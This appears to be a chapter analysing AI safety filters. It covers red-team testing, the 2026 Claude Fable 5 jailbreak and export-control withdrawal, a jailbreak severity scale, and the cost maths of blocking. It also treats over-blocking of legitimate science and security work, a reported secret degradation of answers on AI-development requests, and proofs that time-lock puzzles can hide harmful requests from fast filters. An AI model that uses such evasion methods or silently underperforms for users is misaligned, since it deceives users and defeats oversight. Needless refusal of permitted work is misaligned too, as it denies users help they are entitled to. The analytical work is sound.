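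The testers could see the classifier's scores as they worked, which should help them find weaknesses much sooner than an outsider of equal skill. If a rewording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.85, the tester knows that the change helped even though the filter still blocked the request. An outsider sees only that both versions were blocked and learns almost nothing. However, a determined outsider may have months to search, while a test before release may last only days.

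With this access, the government testers found text that could mislead the classifier, and ciphers and other disguises that hid harmful content from it. They also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak until it became universal. Another of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one exploit, because other attacks could have used the same weakness. The new structure was probably the exchange classifier.

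Sustained testing takes a lot of staff time on both sides, with daily contact during critical periods. It also requires trust, since a list of known weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. Anyone can take part in a public bounty without seeing that list, so it reaches more people with more varied ideas.

A provider could make it harder for attackers to adapt by hiding when its filter blocks a request. Anthropic tried something similar with Fable 5's limits on help with AI development, where the system would switch to a less capable model without telling the user. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company reversed this after AI researchers and developers complained. Honest users who get a worse answer need to know why, so in practice most filters at least reveal to attackers whether a request was blocked.

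### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The most dramatic response to a reported jailbreak so far came in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, its twin with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

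Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. According to an official, the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

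The controls applied to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the findings with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

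If retraining took about the 30 to 40 minutes Anthropic had reported a year earlier, it accounted for very little of the delay. Most of the delay probably came from working out what the jailbreak could do and agreeing on what would count as a fix. Anthropic could have blocked a much wider range of security work for a few days, as it had done with biology when it launched the model. This would have stopped many legitimate users from fixing bugs, but they lost access to the whole model anyway. It isn't clear whether the government would have accepted this.

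### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic maintains that it was minor. When the company tested the findings on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. This suggests that an attacker without access to Fable 5 could have used other models to get the results in Amazon's report.

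Anthropic also says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. It believes the reported technique got only into this margin. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that nobody had bypassed a guardrail at all. She says the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs.

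A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident. The source said the company dismissed the finding as an isolated case when it should have fixed the problem or paused access, which would have made the controls unnecessary. An official said other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, makes a better argument for intervening. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily get past those safeguards, the public version is just as dangerous, and governments already intervene when other technologies pose comparable risks.

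That argument depends on what else the technique could have exposed. Anthropic's comparison with other models is convincing for the outputs in Amazon's report. But a filter that accepts requests to find and fix bugs can't easily distinguish beforehand between bugs that any model would notice and bugs that only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and Fable 5's safeguards had held up well in testing before release. Showing that the technique could never expose such capabilities would require trying it on many hard targets.

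The exploit is also harder to dismiss than the rest. Anthropic's rules, published after the return, treat finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk work, some of which the filter allows. They place exploit development in a higher-risk group that Fable 5 should block. Even if Haiku could have written the same code, Fable 5 produced something its filter was meant to stop. The jailbreak probably had minor consequences, but it revealed a gap in the filter. Officials had to decide within about a day, before most of the comparisons existed.

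The White House made blocking every jailbreak, not just fixing this gap, a condition for approving the model, according to a WIRED report relayed by Park (2026) in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*. Security experts replied that no current technique can guarantee this. Testers can show that particular attacks fail, but they can't try every possible prompt. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that full robustness was probably impossible for any model and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls anyway, so it seems either to have dropped the condition or never to have applied it literally.

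### A draft scale for severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should represent a risk several times greater than the one below.

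Graders score a jailbreak on four axes, including capability gain and breadth. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. Breadth measures how many targets and kinds of attack the jailbreak works on, and one that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.

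The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponisation is high if someone who has the technique can turn it into a working attack with little effort or prompting skill. Discoverability is high if the technique is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with another. This rule prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient result after the scoring, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, so the choice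 of what to compare it with can determine the level by itself.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used Java logging component. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, attackers would have gained a way into systems around the world. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, attackers gain nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero and the level drops to CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

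A severity level therefore needs a date. The floor constrains graders within one assessment, but a later assessment that starts from different tools can reach a lower level. Severity can also rise when the model has not changed. If a confidential technique leaks, its discoverability jumps from zero to the maximum, and a developer who had planned to fix it next month may need to fix it that day.

Updating a filter can also mean relaxing it. Fable 5 should block searches for vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, and there are fewer of these as other models improve. A developer that only adds restrictions will end up blocking work that any rival model would do.

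On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored about zero for capability gain, making it CJS-0. That result is a little convenient for Anthropic, since the scale was drafted after the incident. But Amazon helped draft it, which is some reassurance, and measuring risk by what an attacker gains is reasonable in any case. A harder problem is that measuring capability gain takes time. Anthropic had to compare Fable 5 with a range of other models, and an official deciding overnight would have to guess this score, which is the most important one.

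Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It counts a jailbreak as this severe if, for example, attackers are already using it to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

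### Whether updates make attacks harder

If updating works, attackers should need more time to beat each new version. In Anthropic's public challenge on an early version of its chemical-weapons filters, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, each still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

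Later figures don't show a clear trend. In Anthropic's subsequent bounty, the exchange classifier took longer to beat than the design it replaced, but only one attack beat it on every question. The UK AI Security Institute often beat OpenAI's cyber filters within hours and got partway past those on Fable 5 within days. These tests covered different subjects and gave testers different amounts of help, so their times can't be compared directly. A proper test would have equally skilled teams attack successive versions of one filter with the same access.

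Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an older attack to the cyber filters that launched with Fable 5, so the changes between versions slowed a skilled attacker somewhat. But if Anthropic needs up to ten days for a fix and an expert needs five to get around it, the expert would have a working attack for much of the time. Quick updates probably help most against people who copy published jailbreaks and can't adapt them when they fail.

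An update can protect against copied jailbreaks only if the old prompts stop working, and in December 2026 a security researcher complained that some had not. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to an article in IEEE Spectrum, the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven ways of jailbreaking language models in July. Two of them worked on Claude. The researcher told Anthropic, which marked both as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market launch, the researcher tried one of them again, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer further messages.

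The technique may have been public for much longer. CERT/CC, the institute's centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a note in April 2025 about a jailbreak of the same name that affected Claude and seven other companies' products. If the two jailbreaks are the same, the technique still worked after roughly a year and a half, far longer than the ten days in Anthropic's plan for rapid fixes.

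This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic's strictest filters failed. The harmful answers that the researcher obtained from various models concerned petrol bombs, illegal drugs and uranium enrichment. Anthropic built its classifiers for a small number of the most serious dangers and relies more on the model's own training for the rest, so a jailbreak could work on drugs and still fail on nerve agents. "Resolved" may also have meant only that someone had closed the report. But the complaint is about identical prompts. A developer can store every reported prompt and run it automatically against each new release, which would have caught the problem with almost no effort.

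## Wrongly blocked requests and where the threshold is set

The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return also interrupted more people who were only fixing bugs. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from blocking a legitimate request and how much from allowing a harmful one.

### What a miss costs and what a wrong block costs

Let $M(t)$ be the number of harmful requests that a filter misses at threshold $t$, and $B(t)$ the number of harmless ones it blocks. If a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ on average and a wrong block costs $c_{\text{block}}$, the total cost is

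$$C(t) = c_{\text{miss}}\,M(t) + c_{\text{block}}\,B(t)$$

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases wrong blocks. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the filter missed five harmful exchanges and stopped about 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose a lower threshold would catch three of the five but stop another 20,000 harmless exchanges. The change is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than about 6,700 wrong blocks. If a wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, a miss has to do more than $6,700 of damage. Help with a crude phishing email probably does less than that, and help with working ransomware could easily do more.

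If a filter's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold follows directly. The provider should block a request that has probability $p$ of being harmful when $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,c_{\text{block}}$, which means when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If allowing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is about a 0.01% chance that the request is harmful. The provider should then block even requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless.

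Nobody can measure $c_{\text{miss}}$ for a biological weapon, so in practice the threshold is a judgement. Wrong blocks and misses also harm different people. A blocked user is a customer who may leave, while the victim of a cyberattack usually isn't a customer, so a company that counted only its own losses would block too little. The export controls on Fable 5 gave companies a reason to block more, because they showed that one publicised miss can take a product off the market for weeks.

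### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If disguising a ransomware request lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3, the request gets past a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.1 still blocks it.

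For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories. This is how it intended Fable 5 to treat them in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escaping from a virtual machine | Block everything until access controls improve |
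| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow everything, though some blocks will occur |

Prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, though defenders do use some of them. For example, security teams regularly practise evading detection software to test whether their own would detect an intruder. Prohibited activities can also closely resemble benign ones. Debugging malware is prohibited while reverse-engineering it is benign, and an analyst may do something close to both on the same day.

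The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. False positives are therefore hard to count, because Anthropic intends the blocks in the margin even though they stop harmless requests. A better classifier can reduce these blocks without letting more harm through. A developer can also reduce them by changing the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code than with Fable 5's previous filters, and attributes part of the drop to a decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic deliberately blocked those searches in June and now permits them, so only part of the 60% drop can come from a more accurate classifier.

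### The same request from different people

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and a filter that reads only the text has to give both the same score. At best, the score reflects the share of people sending that text who are criminals. Anthropic says that for high-risk work, the difference lies in who is asking and what authorisation they have.

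Biology has the same problem. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers isolated components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse.

Users can say in the prompt that they are authorised, but so can attackers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, which is a reason to check users' identity outside the conversation.

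Some developers loosen safeguards for users they have verified. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its biological and chemical classifiers after checking by hand that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, there are now two formal programmes. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists can apply for looser biology filters through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but keep the ordinary cyber filters. OpenAI is building a similar programme for selected life-science institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

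Vetting lowers $p$ in the formula. Suppose a request from an anonymous user has a 1% chance of being harmful, and vetting makes malicious senders a thousand times rarer. The chance falls to about 0.001%, which is below the 0.01% threshold, so the provider can allow the request from a vetted laboratory while blocking it from everyone else.

A thief who steals the key to a vetted account also gets its looser filters. Vetting also favours established organisations, because an independent researcher or a student may do equally legitimate work but find it much harder to prove. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it.

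### How often Fable 5's filters stepped in

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news analysis from deeplearning.ai, reported that several outside testers triggered them far more often. A small test from the same period, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless exam questions.

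| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with any intervention | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten tests | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | about 35% |
| *False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The figures differ mainly because the samples contained different amounts of biology, chemistry and security. The filters flagged most of the material in a few fields and very little elsewhere. The clearest example is the exam test, where they blocked 43 of 60 questions in high-school biology, virology, college chemistry and college medicine, and none of 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

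High-school biology had the highest block rate, with all 15 questions blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The test's report emphasizes that only 11 of 15 virology questions were blocked, but with samples this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The report also treats the blocks as errors, although Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology at the time. The computer security result is harder to reconcile with Vals AI's. Perhaps the filters reacted to requests to do security work but not to exam questions about it.

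Rates per session and per exchange are not directly comparable, because a session may contain many exchanges and one flag is enough to count it. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange. That is about five times the 0.05% refusal rate of the narrower filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whereas comparing 5% directly with 0.05% gives a factor of 100. Flags cluster, so the true rate per exchange could be higher, but a wider gap is expected anyway because Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects.

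Testers also differed in how they scored flagged requests. Anthropic's own apps send a flagged request to a less capable Claude model by default. The API, which developers use to build on the model, refuses it unless the developer has set up a fallback. On GPQA Diamond, the set of doctoral-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Claude Opus 4.8 then got right, so the filters must have stopped at least 37.6% of the set. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

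Almost none of this wrongful blocking comes from the model's own training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests in its standard tests. Most of these figures date from June 2026, and Anthropic has since loosened its filter rules for biology and cybersecurity.

### Refusals, partial answers and fallbacks

The harm from a wrong block depends on what the user gets instead of an answer. A plain refusal is the worst outcome for the user, and in automated work it can affect more than the blocked request. In the exam test, each block came back as an error, and according to the test's report, one such error in a subagent can halt the whole session.

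A partial answer keeps some of the value that a refusal would lose. OpenAI introduced a method for this, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse depending on the prompt. Safe completions instead train the model on the safety of its answer, so it learns to be as helpful as it can while staying safe. If someone asks about a dangerous reaction, for example, the model might explain why it is dangerous but leave out the quantities. This suits dual-use questions because the model doesn't have to guess the user's intentions. But the model decides what to leave out, so a jailbreak that deceives it defeats the method. An attacker may also be able to collect the missing details through separate questions.

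With a fallback, the user gets a complete answer from a weaker model. A rough estimate of what the user loses comes from the agent tasks that Fable 5 finished without help, where it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a cleaner measure, because the two differ only in their filters. On the coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, with its production safeguards on, scored 55.8%. On a set of scientific tasks, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 was only 0.7 points.

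A fallback model lowers the cost of a wrong block, which justifies a lower threshold. If it cuts $c_{\text{block}}$ from a dollar to ten cents, the lower threshold in the first example becomes worthwhile once a miss costs more than about $670. But the fallback model has to be safe enough to answer, and its own filters may block the request again.

Fallbacks also have some drawbacks, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the filter again. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, in biology, distillation (copying a model by training another on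 its outputs) and the development of frontier language models. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks and says that these filters raise the fewest false alarms, but customers whose requests they block by mistake still pay.

Anthropic gives no fallback at all to requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

### The hidden limits on AI development

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its classifiers covered, and promised to tell users about every fallback. A paragraph in the 319-page system card described a further restriction, on work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and without the user knowing. According to the passage, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, Anthropic could do this by altering the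 prompt, making small adjustments to the model's weights, or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used the model as much as the average customer, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. They are probably heavy users, which would lower the share, but the limits were still not rare for them.

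The reaction was immediate and hostile. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on June 10, a day after the launch, that the company had decided to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The restriction stayed, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. A narrow set of these requests now falls back openly to Opus 5.

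Anthropic had to defend both the restriction and its secrecy. It justified the restriction by the risk of speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but developers could ignore them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow the frontier down, the leading company should have restricted itself and let everyone else catch up.

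The better argument for secrecy is that visible blocks help attackers refine their prompts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a mostly critical essay, notes that a slightly worse answer gives an automated search much less information than a visible block does.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how long this would work against a capable rival. One expected state-backed developers to learn the pattern within hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full ability in this area can't easily tell what is missing. A rival could still compare the answers with those of other models, and if Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on chip design, the comparison would reveal the weakening. This limits how much the developer could weaken the answers.

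Honest users would have lost some answer quality and, because they couldn't see false alarms, the chance to report them. The essay credits such reports with making earlier classifiers more precise. The restriction could also have grown without outsiders noticing. Even users whose requests were never flagged would have been affected, because they couldn't tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. Suppose Fable 5 gives poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons and to another 0.03% on purpose. About one in 170 poor answers is then deliberate. Researchers in AI safety had more reason than most to wonder about their answers, because their work often resembles frontier development.

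Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't use hidden limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons if such limits resist jailbreaks better. Failing to block a harmful request would do the clearest damage in those two areas, yet Anthropic tells users about blocks in both, so it is hard to see why chip design needed more secrecy.

Anthropic warned, however, that users might see more false positives while it refined the version with visible blocks. This may be partly because a filter needs a wider safety margin when attackers can see what it blocks.

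### Who gets blocked

Some wrong blocks cost far more than the average, and these tend to fall on people whose work is closest to dangerous subjects. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, so wrongly blocking a biologist who could have done the same costs much more than a dollar.

Security staff complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that asking for secure code triggered the filters. Both reports are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own measurements, in which Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did but still more than Opus 5.

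Biology fallbacks fell by 85%, but biologists benefited less than students and patients because the August revision mainly helped with everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and drug design remain largely blocked, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional research in biology. Professionals therefore probably make up a larger share of blocked users than before.

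There is much less evidence about people who write in languages that developers seldom test. The exam questions were in English. Anthropic translated some of its classifiers' training examples, which should help. But a single false positive rate for all traffic can hide a high rate in one language. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is in a language where the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of exchanges, and the rate everywhere else is 0.05%. The overall rate is 0.0545%, so the operator would hardly notice that one group's error rate is ten times everyone else's. A separate test of 10,000 harmless exchanges in that language would produce about 50 false alarms, where the operator expected five.

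## Mathematical limits of filtering

More training examples in a neglected language would probably remove most of the false alarms in that language, but some other errors would remain however much data a developer collected. Separate proofs show this for rules about what a text means and for filters that have less computing time than the model they guard.

### Rules about what a program does

Suppose a provider forbids programs that erase the user's files, and its filter has to classify each program before anyone runs it. One program starts with a long calculation and erases the files only if the calculation finishes. To classify it correctly, the filter has to determine whether the calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no filter can classify every such program correctly. Running the program first doesn't solve the problem,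 because a calculation that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

Glukhov and colleagues applied a more general result, Rice's theorem, to language models. Let $\langle M\rangle$ be the text of a program $M$, let $L(M)$ be the set of inputs it accepts, which stands for its behaviour, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be the behaviours that the provider permits. The permitted programs are

$$P_{TM} = \{\langle M\rangle : L(M) \in \mathbb{P}\}$$

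Unless a provider permits every behaviour or none, the set of programs whose behaviour it permits is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it belongs to the set. Language models write programs, so the same limit applies to a filter that classifies those programs by what they do. It does not apply to a filter that only checks form, for example by searching for words on a list.

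Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A maximum length makes the number of possible texts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could compile the list.

Their second theorem holds even for short texts. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code, and that the provider doesn't know which codes the user can undo. An encrypted copy of a forbidden recipe is as useful as the original to someone with the key, so the provider has to forbid both. But any harmless text is also an encrypted copy of a forbidden text under some code, so the provider has to forbid everything or nothing.

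This argument treats the mere possibility of a code as a violation, so it proves less than it seems to. A code designed to turn one particular weapon recipe into a weather forecast has to contain the recipe, so anyone who has the code doesn't need the model. A general-purpose cipher doesn't contain the recipe, but its output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. If the user explains the cipher in the prompt, an exchange classifier can read the explanation too.

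### Rules that a filter can enforce exactly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that could produce any text. They show that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

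Those infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. For any pattern of use and any target, such as one wrong block in a million, there is a filter that blocks every prohibited text and meets the target. It passes only the texts on a long list of common permitted texts. Nobody could compile this list either, but because it exists, undecidability sets no minimum error rate. But a low average error rate offers little protection against attackers, because they deliberately choose unusual texts.

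A provider can sometimes change the rule into one that a filter can enforce. If it accepts only programs that finish within a million steps, the filter can run each one in isolation and observe what it does. A monitor can also stop a running program when it tries to erase a file. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no errors if someone can list the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can detect and stop every action. Filters on an agent's tool calls also intervene when the agent tries to act, but many of their rules are less clear-cut than whether a command erases a file. For example, a filter may have to judge whether the user wanted the file erased.

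*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical example. A filter that searched each answer for a fixed set of secret values leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. But the filter only blocks answers that contain certain strings, so an answer could still reveal a secret by encoding it.

News reports on these limits tend to leave out the conditions under which they hold. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by the researcher Vassilev, modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that for every set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat it. Taken literally, this is too broad, since no prompt gets past a filter that blocks everything. The proof also doesn't show attackers how to find the prompt.

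### Filters with less time than the model

Undecidability limits even a filter with unlimited time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that are much faster than the model, as most are. Their idea is that a harmful request can be hidden in a prompt so that uncovering it takes longer than the filter has. The filter then has to decide without being able to tell whether the prompt contains a harmful request.

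The box is a time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. Its maker picks two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks a starting number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

To find $r^{2^t} \bmod n$, a solver starts with $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$ each time. Without $p$ and $q$, there is no known way to skip steps or split them among several computers. The maker knows both primes, so they can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

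For example, with $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings give 16. The maker instead divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and $t$ is a billion, the maker needs only a few thousand operations.

The theorem starts with a source $G$ of harmless prompts, which has to be varied enough to provide plenty of randomness, and an ordinary model $M$. For these, Ball and colleagues construct an attacker's prompt generator $G'$ and a modified model $M'$. Given a harmful request $m$, the generator writes a prompt that makes $M'$ respond almost exactly as $M$ would respond to $m$. On nearly all harmless prompts, $M'$ behaves just like $M$. And for every filter $F$ that runs much faster than $t$ steps,

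$$\big|\Pr[F \text{ flags } G'(m)] - \Pr[F \text{ flags } G]\big| \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ shrinks towards zero as the puzzles get larger. If the filter flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, it catches only about 0.05% of these harmful ones. To catch more, it would have to block more of everything.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts $m$ with the puzzle's solution as the key, so that the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker then generates a prompt from $G$, using these digits in place of the random ones a language model normally uses to choose its words. The prompt therefore reads like any other. $M'$ recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If a fast filter could recognise such prompts, it could extract information about the solution too early, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle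 is secure.

Nobody has proved that assumption, though decades of experience support it. Quantum computers would break the 1996 puzzle, but cryptographers have since built others based on a problem that may resist quantum attacks.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key. These versions need weaker assumptions and hold for any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model. The shared-key version requires a model that already has the secret key, because the filter could read a key that the user put in the prompt.

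### Constructed models and real ones

The theorem establishes that there are models that a fast filter can't protect. One is $M'$, which is built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as true of every filter-based system.

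They have two replies. The first is that a filter from an outside body that can't inspect the model should work for any model, including a badly behaved one. The second is that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The first reply is convincing for a regulator or a customer who doesn't trust the developer, but less so for a company that filters its own model and has no reason to build in a puzzle-solving mode.

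A real model would also have to decode the request correctly and then agree to help. Disguising a request only slightly reduces the newest models' ability, but refusal training may still stop a model from helping once it has understood the request. $M'$ lacks this safeguard if the original model complies with harmful requests.

The formal theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $t$ is the number of steps the puzzle takes and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, a puzzle of a trillion steps would defeat filters that take up to roughly a million. The theorem would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's time. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability,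 which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

A time-lock puzzle also only delays detection, because a monitor that searches stored logs overnight could spend as long on a prompt as the model did. Doing this for all traffic would take a lot of compute.

### Why longer reasoning widens the gap

The puzzle's steps have to happen one after another, so solving it depends on how many operations a system can perform in sequence. A 60-layer model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning performs 1.2 million layer computations in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 60-layer classifier that reads the prompt in one pass performs only 60, because it processes all the tokens in parallel. This is a 20,000-fold gap, and it becomes ten times as wide if the model reasons for ten times as long. A filter that writes 500 tokens of reasoning reduces the original gap to 40-fold,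 which is a better argument for filters that reason than most benchmark results.

Longer reasoning can also help the defender. If the model writes the decoded request in its trace, a monitor can read it there without having to decode it. The gap therefore matters most for input classifiers, and for models that can decode the request without writing it down.

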